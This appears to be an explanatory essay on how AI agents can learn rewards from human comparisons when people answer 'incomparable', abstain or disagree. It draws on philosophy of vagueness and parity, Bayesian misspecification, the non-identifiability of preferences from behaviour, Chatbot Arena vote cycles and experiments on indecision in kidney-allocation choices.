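Philosophers who accept that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good still disagree about how the careers are related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang argued in a 2002 paper that such options can be on a par, a fourth relation alongside "better", "worse" and "equally good". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Her argument uses an imagined line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and therefore comparable with him. She holds that one small difference in a single respect can't make two very different but comparable things impossible to compare. On that principle, Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

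Chang's argument may rely on small-step reasoning, which can lead to absurd conclusions. For example, removing one hair never seems to make someone bald, so the same reasoning implies that a person who loses every hair is not bald.

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, a chapter in a collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, the philosopher John Broome argues that apparent incomparability is the kind of vagueness that "bald" has. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from pure red to bluish purple. Pure red is definitely redder than the orange and bluish purple definitely isn't, but for some colours in between it is unclear. Anyone can see both colours, so it is unclear because "redder than" has no precise boundary, not because information is missing.

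A sharpening is any acceptable way of drawing a precise boundary, and a claim is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. This is the unanimity rule again, with each candidate reward as a sharpening of "better". On Broome's view, "click" and "smile" could be two sharpenings of "makes people happy". If they rank A and B in opposite orders, the claim that A is better than B is neither definitely true nor definitely false, whereas incomparability would make it false. But it is definitely true that either A or B is better, because each candidate ranks one above the other.

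The small-improvement argument then fails at its first step. Even if the pie is neither definitely better nor definitely worse than the sorbet, it doesn't follow that the pie is neither better nor worse. Espinoza (2008) objects in *The small improvement argument* that, for this reason, the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness.

Broome once made a more ambitious argument, based on what he called the collapsing principle. If Y is definitely not better than X, but it is unclear whether X is better than Y, then X has the stronger claim, and the principle says that X is definitely better. Where this holds, all apparent incomparability is vagueness. Broome now concedes that it doesn't always hold, because of a counterexample from Luke Elson. Elson prefers large countries for his holidays and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't,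 and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, and France may be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better, and therefore definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction. Elson still defends the vagueness view and argues that it explains most of the puzzling features of incomparability without the principle.

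Broome's main argument is now about a pair of choices. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who had to choose between caring for his mother and escaping to Britain to join the Free French Forces. In Broome's version, the student is offered a fairly safe journey on the first day and stays at home. On the second day only a more dangerous journey is available, and he takes it. If staying is incomparable with both journeys, each choice was permissible, yet he ends up with a worse journey than he could have had. If the comparison is only vague, then however it is made precise, one of his choices was wrong, because either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous one. So he definitely went wrong, even if nothing determines on which day.

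This is an advantage for the vagueness view, but Chang objects to that view. She argues that if it is indeterminate which option is better, a person can reasonably settle the matter any way they like, and hard choices don't feel like that. People don't agonise over exactly where baldness begins, but they might if something important depended on it, as with the happiness of people with amnesia. So high stakes could make a vague question hard even if there is no fourth relation.

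### Learning from people who answer "incomparable"

An agent that allows for incomparable options needs a model of how people report them. Drago and colleagues let people answer "A is better", "B is better", "equally good" or "incomparable". They assume that people judge options by several objectives at once, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. People tend to state a preference when one option is better on every objective, and to answer "incomparable" when the objectives conflict.

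Each answer gets a score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score, as in the Boltzmann formula. With two objectives, and with g₁ and g₂ for A's lead over B on each, the scores are

"A is better": (g₁ + g₂) / 2

"B is better": −(g₁ + g₂) / 2

"Equally good": s

"Incomparable": γ |g₁ − g₂| / √2 + t

The numbers s and t set how readily a person gives the last two answers, and γ sets how strongly conflict pushes them towards "incomparable". With s = 1, t = 0 and γ = 0.57, the model gives these probabilities:

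| Options | g₁ and g₂ | "A" | "B" | "Equally good" | "Incomparable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on both objectives | 0 and 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| The same, with A improved by 2 on both | 2 and 2 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| In conflict | 4 and −4 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| The same, with A improved by 2 on both | 6 and −2 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

The model reproduces the small-improvement pattern. When the options start out equal, the improvement makes A the most common answer, but when they conflict, most people still answer "incomparable" after the same improvement.

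Such a model is harder to fit than Bradley-Terry. People should answer "incomparable" often when A is far ahead on one objective and far behind on the other, and less often when the options are equal. The loss for that answer is therefore low at both extremes and higher in between. A convex loss, which is easy to minimise, can't have this shape. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex loss for every answer.

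Training may therefore get stuck on a fit that isn't the best. If it finds the best fit, the error in the predicted answers has an upper limit that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers. If it gets stuck, the limit includes an extra term that grows with how often people answer "incomparable" and doesn't shrink with more data. The researchers give a procedure that avoids this problem for two objectives, but leave three objectives as an open question.

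How much the agent can learn about the rewards themselves also depends on the number of objectives, which the researchers assume it knows. If there are two, unlimited and varied answers determine both rewards, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. If there are three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards predict exactly the same answers. The researchers suspect that four possible answers carry too little information to separate many objectives.

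However many objectives there are, answers do determine the sum of the rewards. In this model, the probability of "A" divided by that of "B" is exp(g₁ + g₂), just as in a Bradley-Terry model whose single reward is the sum. So even people who usually answer "incomparable" would reveal a complete ranking through their occasional definite answers. An agent could use the sum to rank every pair, but it would be assuming that people endorse a particular trade-off between the objectives. That they most often answer "incomparable" suggests they don't.

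Drago and colleagues acknowledge that people may also be unable to compare options because the request is ambiguous or because they lack information. Their model covers only conflicts between objectives, and they illustrate it in a simulated grid world. An agent can use the model to learn from incomparability, but only once it has reason to believe that people are reporting incomparability.

### Hidden facts and early verdicts

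Lasting disagreement doesn't prove that there is no fact to find. Two people can argue for years about which of two locked boxes is heavier, and one may still be heavier. A defender of indeterminacy can reply that everyone knows a key and a set of scales would settle that argument. In the case of clicks and smiles, people may have looked at the designer's intentions, the reasons behind them and their own considered judgements, and be unable to name anything else that would bear on the question. This makes a hidden fact less plausible but doesn't rule it out.

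The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers think logic or language rules out incomparability. On one version of this view, the way comparatives work guarantees that one of any two things is at least as good as the other. Even if these philosophers are right, it could still be indeterminate which complete ranking "better" refers to. Broome's view, for instance, allows every sharpening of "better" to rank all the options.

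Timothy Williamson's account of vagueness is a more serious challenge. He argues that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. As someone loses hair, there is an exact point at which "he is bald" becomes true, but we can't find it by counting hairs or thinking about the word. If "makes people happy" works like this, one candidate reward is right and people can never know which.

The theory keeps ordinary logic intact, whereas on Broome's account "A is better or B is better" can be true when neither half is, which is an odd meaning for "or". Sharp boundaries are also hard to avoid, because a set of rewards has its own boundary between the candidates that belong in it and those that don't, and that boundary can be as hard to draw as the one it replaced. But it is still hard to believe that anything about how people use the word "happy" could put the boundary exactly between clicks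 and smiles when every speaker is unsure.

Williamson's view and indeterminacy have much the same consequence for an agent that asks questions, because in both cases no answer will show which candidate is right. They differ in what the agent should believe, because it makes sense to have probabilities for "click" and "smile" only if there is a hidden fact for them to be about. In that case, a small improvement to A can break a tie.

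The strongest practical objection is that an agent may declare a question indeterminate too soon. In one of Armstrong's own examples, an agent works as both a police officer and a social worker. Its training rewarded it for making people happy and for enforcing the law, but never in the same situation, so it doesn't know what to do when the two conflict. Later it learns to recognise whether its programmers approve, and sees that both rewards were special cases of approval. The new reward also covers cases where the two conflict. An agent that had already settled on a permanent mix of happiness and law enforcement would have missed this reward.

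An agent can guard against this by treating indeterminacy as one hypothesis among several and reopening the question whenever it learns a new feature or someone offers a new reason. Ruling out indeterminacy is also risky, because an agent that is sure there is an answer may keep asking until chance or its own choice of questions produces one.

Even if an agent correctly concludes that nothing settles a question, the question may have an answer later, because people may have made up their minds by then. Armstrong imagines that someone engineers a race of human-like beings who strongly want to be slaves but don't enjoy it. Existing values don't clearly settle whether these beings should get what they want, but he thinks people could develop values that do. Chang likewise holds that when people's existing reasons run out, they can create new ones by committing themselves to an option.

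## Can answers alone tell these explanations apart?

Persistent disagreement may come from slips, a near-tie, a question that nothing settles, or people who have no preference. If the right explanation isn't on the agent's list, more answers can make the agent very confident for no good reason instead of making it doubtful.

### Confidence from coin flips

Suppose people answer the question about clicks and smiles as if they were flipping a fair coin, but the happy-people agent considers only "click" and "smile". With a scaled gap of 2 and even odds at the start,

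log-odds of "click" = 2 × (number of "A"s − number of "B"s)

One answer's lead over the other averages zero over many runs, but it can drift away from zero in a single run. Its standard deviation is √n after n answers, which is 5 after 25 answers.

With 25 answers, any split other than 13 to 12 gives a lead of at least 3. A lead of 3 gives log-odds of 6, and exp(6) is about 403, so the agent favours one candidate by at least 400 to 1. Of the 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 possible sequences of answers, 5,200,300 have 13 "A"s and as many have 12, so the chance of a 13–12 split is 31%. The agent therefore has a 69% chance of favouring a candidate that the answers don't support by at least 400 to 1. After 1,000 answers, the chance is 92%.

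Yang and Zhu (2018) call this the fair-coin paradox in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*. They were trying to explain why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees often give almost 100% probability to trees that contradict each other. In their example, the coin is fair, but the two hypotheses are that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, only 27% of runs leave both hypotheses with probabilities between 1% and 99%, and after a million tosses fewer than 1% do.

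The problem remains even if one hypothesis is slightly closer to the truth. When Yang and Zhu replaced 40% with 42%, the better hypothesis was certain to get nearly all the probability after enough tosses. But in 15% of runs of 1,000 tosses, the worse one still got a probability above 99%.

More data usually corrects a bad prior but, as *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes, generally doesn't correct a bad model of how the data arise. One possible remedy is to give each observation less weight. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) found that this worked far better than standard Bayesian updating in experiments where the model was wrong. With coin flips and only two candidates, it only delays the problem. If each answer has half the weight, the agent needs a lead of 6 instead of 3 to reach odds of 400 to 1, which takes about four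 times as many answers.

### Adding "nothing favours either"

A better remedy is to add a third hypothesis, "nothing favours either", which gives each answer a probability of one half. An "A" has a probability of 0.88 under "click", so it changes the log-odds of the third hypothesis over "click" by log(0.5 / 0.88) = −0.57. A "B" changes them by log(0.5 / 0.12) = +1.43. If both answers are equally common, the average change is

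(−0.57 + 1.43) / 2 = 0.43

The third hypothesis gains the same amount over "smile". After n answers, its log-odds over "click" are 0.43n minus the lead of "A" over "B". The first term grows in proportion to n, while the lead typically grows only as √n, so the third hypothesis eventually becomes more probable than either "click" or "smile".

Suppose 25 answers split 14 to 11 in favour of "click". An agent that considers only "click" and "smile" favours "click" by 403 to 1. If the agent also considers a third hypothesis, "nothing favours either", and gives all three equal odds at the start, the same answers favour the third hypothesis over "click" by about 2,500 to 1. If all 25 answers are coin flips, "click" or "smile" beats the third hypothesis only when the split is 18 to 7 or wider, which happens about 4% of the time.

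Including the third hypothesis does little harm when it is wrong. If "click" is right, each answer lowers the log-odds of "nothing favours either" by about 0.33 on average.

But the third hypothesis predicts only that answers will split evenly, and several explanations would lead to that prediction. People may find A and B equally good. They may press buttons without reading. Half of them may firmly prefer clicks and the other half smiles. Or there may be no fact about which is better. If the agent asks each person once and requires a choice, all of these explanations can give every sequence of answers the same probability. By Bayes' rule, no number of answers would then change the odds between them.

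### The same behaviour from opposite preferences

The difficulty goes beyond coin flips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't determine both what people want and what mistakes they make. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward R and a planner p. The planner covers everything that turns the reward into actions, including all of the person's biases, so that

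p(R) = π

where π is the person's policy. An agent that knows π perfectly still sees only the result of combining p with R. For any reward at all, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour.

Suppose someone always chooses a click without a smile. They may want clicks and choose well, want smiles and always choose the worse option, or want neither and press the first button out of habit. Watching them in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation can fit the new behaviour too.

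Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They construct three explanations that are absurd but almost as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces their behaviour whatever the reward is.
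- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and fails every time.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three need only a few short instructions beyond that. A sensible explanation also has to specify which behaviour is a mistake. For example, people offer more or less for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. A sensible explanation treats this as a bias, but doesn't treat paying more for better chocolate as one.

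Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra information makes sensible explanations longer than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture and the weakest part of their case. Human behaviour is complicated, so a complicated account of desires and biases might still be the shortest way to produce it. One could make a similar argument against Occam's razor in physics, where the absurd law "whatever happens, happens" fits every observation.

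Their result about opposite rewards is harder to avoid. If a planner p with a reward R explains the behaviour, so does the reward −R with a planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then acts as p would. This reversed pair takes about as long to describe as the original, so a preference for simpler explanations barely helps to choose between them. Shejole and colleagues' method for judging workers has the same ambiguity, so it has to assume that most workers are honest.

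Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. These are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and an agent can't learn them from observation alone. An agent that asks people about their own mistakes still needs assumptions to decide when to believe the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values can shift with the order of the questions.

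An agent therefore must make some assumptions, but modest ones may be enough. It might assume that people usually pick what they prefer, or that a misclick today doesn't affect tomorrow's answer. Calibration on practice questions also needs such an assumption.

### Close options and hidden differences

Even if people mostly pick what they prefer, an even split may come from a near-tie or from a large difference that few people notice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* models both cases by writing the log-odds of answering "A" as

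log-odds of "A" = η + β × gap

Here the reward gap is the difference in reward that people would see if they considered everything relevant. The attention multiplier β sets how much of that gap affects their answers, and it can vary between questions. The default η represents any tendency towards one answer that is unrelated to the gap, such as a habit of picking the first option.

Suppose 55% of people answer "A", which corresponds to log-odds of 0.2. The model can explain this in very different ways:

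| Explanation | Default η | Attention β | Gap in favour of A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is barely better | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A is much better, but few people notice | 0 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 |
| B is better, but people tend to pick the first option | 1.2 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

The paper proves that this ambiguity is general when the agent has only passive comparisons, meaning records of which option people chose. For any set of rewards and any values of β, setting η to the observed log-odds minus β times the gap reproduces the data exactly. If defaults are ruled out, any reward that agrees with the majority on each pair still fits, because the agent can set β to the log-odds divided by the gap. The agent can then learn from the data which option is better, but not by how much.

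When attention and the default are both zero, people are equally likely to choose either option, however much better one is. When the agent knows β and there are no defaults, low attention also means it needs more answers. To tell a gap of 2 from a gap of −2 with at most a 5% chance of error, it needs at least 82 answers if β is 0.1 and about 8,100 if β is 0.01, according to the paper's lower bound. Showing people the overlooked difference may take less effort than asking them for more answers.

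### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Comparisons can sometimes show that the standard model, in which a single reward explains the answers through the Bradley-Terry formula, is wrong. Under this model, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons add up to zero, because each option's reward is added once and subtracted once.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an example with three options, where X is better than Y, Y is better than Z, and people notice the difference between Y and Z much more easily than the other two differences. They prefer X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 60% of the time, and Y to Z 88% of the time. The log-odds around the loop from X to Y to Z and back to X sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 rather than 0, so no single reward fits. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks Y above X, even though the majority is right about every pair.

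The paper looks for this pattern in 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. After excluding ties and pairs of language models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, it had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The best-fitting single reward left 4.2% of the log-odds unexplained, measured as a vote-weighted sum of squares. In votes simulated from a Bradley-Terry model, chance alone left an average of 2.5% unexplained and rarely left 4.2% or more (p = 0.008).

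This result is decent evidence against a single reward behind the pooled votes, but the effect is small, and the p-value rose to 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side. The result is weak evidence about attention. The excess was largest for coding questions, where answers may be hard to check, but each subject had too little data for a reliable test.

Pooling people with different preferences can also create cycles, as *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) explains. Suppose one person ranks three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, even though each person's ranking is consistent and each may have paid full attention. The Arena cycles therefore suggest that the standard model is missing something,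 but they don't show what it is.

Measuring how people answer can add information that their choices lack. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* reanalyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice provided almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while each response time provided 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But these questions had right answers. When a question is about values, a slow response might mean a near-tie, a hidden difference or a conflict between two things the person cares about.

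### What would change under each explanation

An agent can learn more by changing the question and seeing how the answers change. The table gives the most natural predictions, assuming people answer afresh each time, notice the bonus and value it.

| Change | Slip | Near-tie | Indeterminacy | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Mostly the same answer | Answers vary | Answers may vary, or the person may stick to an arbitrary choice | Answers vary or follow a habit |
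| Allow more thought | Fewer mistakes | A small difference may become clear | Reasons remain on both sides | The person may form a preference on the spot |
| Reword the question | Little change | A slight nudge can change the answer | The answer may follow whichever reason the wording stresses | The answer follows the wording |
| Allow abstention | Few abstain | Many say "about equal" | Many say "cannot say" | Many say "don't know" or "don't care" |
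| Add a small bonus to one option | The better option usually still wins | The improved option usually wins | The person remains torn | The bonus may decide the answer |

Repeating the question is the best way to separate slips from the other explanations. If someone picks the better option 88% of the time, two independent answers will match 79% of the time, compared with 50% for someone at an exact tie. Repetition also shows whether an even split comes from people who waver or from two groups who are each sure. It doesn't separate a near-tie from a lack of preference, since answers may vary in both cases. A habit of picking the option in a certain position can also look like a firm preference, so the agent should sometimes swap the order of the options.

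Rewording a question helps separate a firm preference from an answer made up on the spot. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends equivalent wordings for this purpose, along with repeated questions to detect missing preferences and random ordering to detect careless answers. These checks can miss a consistent misunderstanding of the question. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answer each time they are asked, even if the developer meant "emotionally supportive". Similarly, a person may consistently say that a click is "better" because they think the question is about survey results.

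If people think more about a question, they should make fewer slips, and they may notice a difference they had overlooked. This works best if the agent also gives them the missing information, such as whether the person who clicked was bored. If people know everything relevant and still see strong reasons on both sides, it becomes more plausible that the question has no determinate answer.

Letting people abstain separates the explanations only if they have more than one way to abstain. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes indifference from conflict. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag is indifferent because they have no reason to prefer either, while someone deciding between their mother and 1,000 strangers is conflicted because they have strong reasons on both sides. A single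 "can't decide" button would record the same answer for both. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) adds that people may also hesitate because both options are bad or both are attractive.

By the small-improvement argument, adding the bonus to one option is the best way to tell a near-tie from indeterminacy. If A and B are equally good and the bonus adds a scaled gap of 1, the share choosing the improved option should rise from 50% to 73%, but if people are torn, it should stay close to 50%. When the tie is real, about 27 independent answers are enough on average to favour a tie over indeterminacy by 20 to 1.

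This test also guards against calling every inconsistency a tie. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) recounts a warning that Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak gave in 1959. If a researcher counts every cycle, and every case where someone picks A and later B, as indifference, then indifference will seem to be everywhere. A bonus makes the claim testable, because a person who really is indifferent should respond to it.

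The agent also needs to ask whether people prefer the improved version of A to the plain one. If they choose between those two at random, they either didn't notice the bonus or didn't care about it, and the agent learns nothing about A and B from the test. Even if they do prefer the improved version, a hidden difference between A and B could outweigh the bonus, as with the pie and the sorbet. The test therefore gives stronger evidence against a near-tie than for indeterminacy.

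Indeterminacy and a lack of preference are the hardest to separate, because in both cases answers can change from day to day and with the wording. The bonus helps somewhat, since a person with no competing reasons should usually take it. Asking for reasons may help too, but someone who had none may think of some because the agent asked. If they then settle on "A", the agent can't tell from the answer whether they already preferred A or came to prefer it because of the question.

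## Does "I cannot decide" mean the options are close?

The threshold model treats an abstention as a sign that the reward gap is small. *Indecision Modeling* tests this assumption by asking participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependent children, and read that the patient who did not get it would probably die within a year.

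### Coin flips and forced choices

In the first study, everyone answered the same 15 questions. One group of 62 people could answer "flip a coin", while another group of 60 had to pick a patient. On every question, the same patient got more votes in both groups, so the researchers called this one the majority patient. The first group gave 581 votes to majority patients, 74 to minority patients and 275 to the coin. The size of the majority depends on what happens to the coin votes:

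| Group and treatment of coin votes | Majority | Minority | Majority share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed, coin votes dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin allowed, coin votes split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |
| No coin allowed | 751 | 149 | 83% |

Dropping the coin votes gives a larger majority than people produce when they have to choose, and splitting them evenly gives a smaller majority. Both differences were significant (p < 0.01), but the test treats every vote as independent even though each person cast 15.

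If the two groups are comparable, majority patients would have received about 776 of the first group's 930 votes had there been no coin option. They received 581 with the option, so they would have gained about 195 of the 275 coin votes. Undecided people would therefore lean towards the majority patient about 71% of the time.

The researchers conclude that people don't abstain only when the options are nearly equivalent. Their result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the threshold model also predicts that people who have to choose will favor one option. Someone with a slight preference for A may abstain when they can and pick A when they can't. I fitted the threshold model to the first group's answers on each of the 13 questions where both patients got some of that group's votes. It predicts an average majority of 80% when people have to choose, and the second group's average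 was 82%. The study rules out two crude ways of handling abstentions, but small gaps between the options could still explain most abstentions.

The threshold model fits one question badly. In the first group, 35 people flipped the coin, 22 picked the majority patient and 5 picked the other. The model predicts that 71% would pick the majority patient if forced to choose, but in the second group 54 of 60 people (90%) did. This is the worst fit of the 13 questions, so chance may have exaggerated the gap, but the researchers describe a case that would produce the same pattern. Two patients are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. If forced to choose, people would overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin.

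People can easily see that three drinks are fewer than four, but they may think that one drink shouldn't decide who lives. The threshold model can't represent this. An agent that learned only from forced answers would treat the extra drink as important, since a 90% majority corresponds to a scaled gap of 2.2.

### Five explanations for a coin flip

*Indecision Modeling* turns several possible reasons for indecision into formulas. Each answer gets a score that determines its probability, as in Drago and colleagues' model. In the formulas, u(A) is how much the person values giving the kidney to patient A, and λ is a threshold. The score for "B" is the score for "A" with the patients swapped.

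The same two patients can lead to very different predictions. Suppose a person judges patients on two features. A is worth 3 on the first and 0 on the second, while B is worth 0 and 1, so u(A) = 3 and u(B) = 1. With λ = 1, the models give these probabilities of a coin flip:

| Reason for flipping | Score for "A" | Score for the coin | Chance of a coin flip | Chance if both patients are worth 3 more |
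|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference | u(A) − u(B) | λ | 27% | 27% |
| Large difference | u(A) − u(B) | 2 × size of the difference − λ | 73% | 73% |
| Both options bad | u(A) | λ | 11% | 1% |
| Both options good | u(A) | 2 × the lower of u(A) and u(B) − λ | 11% | 71% |
| Neither dominant | A's smallest lead on any feature | λ | 87% | 87% |

The researchers find the large-difference model counterintuitive and include it for completeness. In the "neither dominant" model, the person tends to flip a coin unless one patient is better on every feature. Here A's smallest lead is −1, because B is ahead by 1 on the second feature.

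The "both good" model also depends partly on closeness. The coin gets the highest score only if the less valued patient's value exceeds λ by more than the difference between the two patients' values. The paper's appendix uses a version without this condition, so it is unclear exactly what a good fit for this model means.

The last column suggests how an agent could test why people abstain. The agent can improve both options by the same amount and ask again. More abstentions would suggest that people hesitate because both options are good, and fewer would suggest that they hesitate because both are bad. If the number of abstentions doesn't change, the reason is probably how the options differ.

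People who would rather flip a coin still have to answer when there isn't one. The researchers assume that with probability q they reconsider until they settle on a patient, and otherwise they guess:

P(forced "A") = P("A") + P(coin) × [q × P("A") / (P("A") + P("B")) + (1 − q) / 2]

Setting q to 1 is equivalent to dropping the coin votes, and setting it to 0 is equivalent to splitting them evenly. The totals from the first study imply a q of about 0.54, roughly halfway between the two. But on the question with 35 coin flips, even q = 1 gives a majority of 81%, below the observed 90%.

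### Which explanation fits whom

The second study had 132 people in each group, after the researchers removed those who failed attention checks. Each person compared 40 randomly generated pairs of patients. The researchers fitted each model to 20 of each person's answers and tested it on the other 20. They left out 26 people who had the option to flip a coin but never did. For comparison, they tested a standard choice model, a model that answers at random and a small neural network.

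| Model that predicted a person best | Coin allowed (106 people) | No coin allowed (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 27% | 20% |
| Large difference | 10% | 23% |
| Both options bad | 8% | 1% |
| Both options good | 21% | 1% |
| Neither dominant | 0% | 2% |
| Standard choice model | 5% | 3% |
| Random answers | 1% | 5% |
| Neural network | 28% | 46% |

One of the five explanations ranked first for 70 of the people who could flip a coin. For 29 of those 70, it was the small-difference model, so closeness was the most common explanation but not the majority.

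These rankings are unreliable for any one person, because twenty answers are few for estimating both a threshold and how much someone cares about three features. The models also predicted similarly well, so their order could easily be due to chance. For a typical person in the coin group, the "both good" model gave the held-out answers an average probability of about 44%, the small-difference model 43% and the standard model 41%, compared with 33% for random answering.

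The neural network's results show how little 20 answers can establish. It fitted the training answers almost perfectly, but for a typical person in the coin group it predicted new answers slightly worse than random answering. But when the researchers trained a network on half the answers of 100 people, it predicted the whole group better than any of the five explanations. People's answers therefore seem to contain patterns that none of the five explanations captures.

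The results from the group without a coin are even harder to interpret. The two difference models did far better than the other three explanations, but this may be a side effect of the fitting. The researchers capped the weight any model could give to a feature, and the difference models' scores double the effect of a difference between the patients, so these models could represent stronger preferences than the others.

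The "neither dominant" model did badly in both groups, but this doesn't show that conflicting reasons are unimportant. The model scores each patient only by that patient's worst feature. If patient A is 40 years younger than patient B but has one more drink, A's youth adds nothing to the score. Drago and colleagues' model avoids this by measuring the conflict separately from the overall preference.

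### Doubt, fairness and responsibility

People describe several kinds of difficulty when they can explain themselves. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the public about similar kidney decisions. One participant felt that the patients' advantages and disadvantages cancelled out, and chose the patient who had waited longest. Four wanted more information, which they said might change their answer. Another liked the idea of a computer deciding, because then they wouldn't have to feel guilty. Several ignored small differences in features they considered relevant, which is consistent with the example of the extra drink.

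Twenty interviews can't show how common each reason is, but they show that a forced answer may reflect a tiebreaker. If someone breaks a tie by choosing the patient who has waited longest, an agent that sees only that choice might overestimate how much waiting time matters to the person choosing.

The answer "flip a coin" is also ambiguous because a coin flip is itself a way of allocating the kidney. The answer can reflect views about how to choose as well as doubt about which patient to choose. If only the outcome mattered, a coin flip would be worth the average of the two outcomes, which is never more than the better one. Someone who thinks A is slightly better but still wants a coin flip must therefore care about something else. They may think both patients deserve a chance, or not want to be responsible for the decision. *Indecision Modeling* acknowledges both possibilities and cites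 research in which people avoided "playing god".

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, make the same point about economics experiments, where people may randomise because they enjoy gambling. They avoided the problem by asking people directly. In their experiment, 639 people compared pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. People could rank one gamble above the other, say they ranked both exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. The researchers ignored the "don't know" answers, used the rest to estimate what each person liked, and paid bonuses based on that estimate, so people had a reason not to guess.

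About 39% of people answered "don't know" at least once, but they gave that answer in only around 3% of comparisons. They used "don't know" and "exactly the same" differently. When both options were the same gamble, 93% answered "exactly the same" and fewer than 1% answered "don't know". When the two gambles had different hidden payoffs, "don't know" rose to 36%.

The gambles that people couldn't rank also had less similar payoffs than the ones they ranked equally. The average distance between the payoffs was 9.2 for "don't know" and 6.0 for "exactly the same" in one set of comparisons, and 6.3 and 4.7 in the other. This suggests that people often say "don't know" because they struggle to trade one payoff against another. It doesn't prove that the gambles differed more in value, since two very different gambles can be equally good. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) also found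 that about half of its participants behaved as if they couldn't rank some options. Mistakes didn't explain their behaviour, and neither did intransitive indifference, which can arise when differences are too small to notice.

### Separate answers for separate reasons

The happy-people agent, which asks whether a click without a smile (A) is better than a smile without a click (B), could therefore offer a separate answer for each reason:

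| Answer | What it suggests | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| "About equal" | The reward gap is small | Raise the probability of "either", which rewards A and B equally |
| "Both unacceptable" | Both rewards are low | Lower the probability of "click", "smile" and "either", and look for a missing candidate |
| "Strong reasons on both sides" | Clicks and smiles both matter and conflict | Consider keeping a set of rewards, and test whether a small bonus settles the choice |
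| "Not mine to decide" | The person objects to making this choice | Leave the odds unchanged, and ask who should decide or how |
| "I need more information" | The question leaves out something relevant | Provide the information and ask again |

"Both unacceptable" is especially informative here because it suggests that people care about something other than clicks, such as whether the agent solved their problem. Under "click", A earns the full reward, so someone who cares only about clicks has no reason to reject it.

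Suppose the agent offers a single "can't decide" button instead. Six people press it because they don't think the decision is theirs, but the agent treats each press as an answer of "about equal". With the settings used earlier (β = 2 and δ = 1), each press favours "either" over "click" by about 2.1 to 1. After six presses, the odds are about 80 to 1, even though none of the six people expressed a view about clicks or smiles.

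The agent can also ask undecided people which way they lean, since the first kidney study suggests that many do. Nielsen and Rigotti describe an earlier experiment in which people could mark choices they were unsure about but still had to make them, and 87% reported some uncertainty. By recording both the choice and the uncertainty, the agent can learn which way someone leans without mistaking that for a firm preference. But if someone objects to the choice itself, the agent shouldn't treat their lean as permission to act.

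Another way to record ties is to let people pick both options. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), 138 people chose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most chose fairly consistently and revealed at least one tie, typically more than three. But picking both is poorly suited to reporting that both options are unacceptable or that someone else should decide.

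More buttons won't help if people can't tell why they are undecided, and a long list may encourage them to avoid difficult questions. Nielsen and Rigotti tested only two kinds of abstention, and they asked about gambles, not values. A developer should therefore test the labels on questions where the correct label is known before letting an agent rely on people's choices. For example, a question could compare an option with itself or leave out an essential fact.

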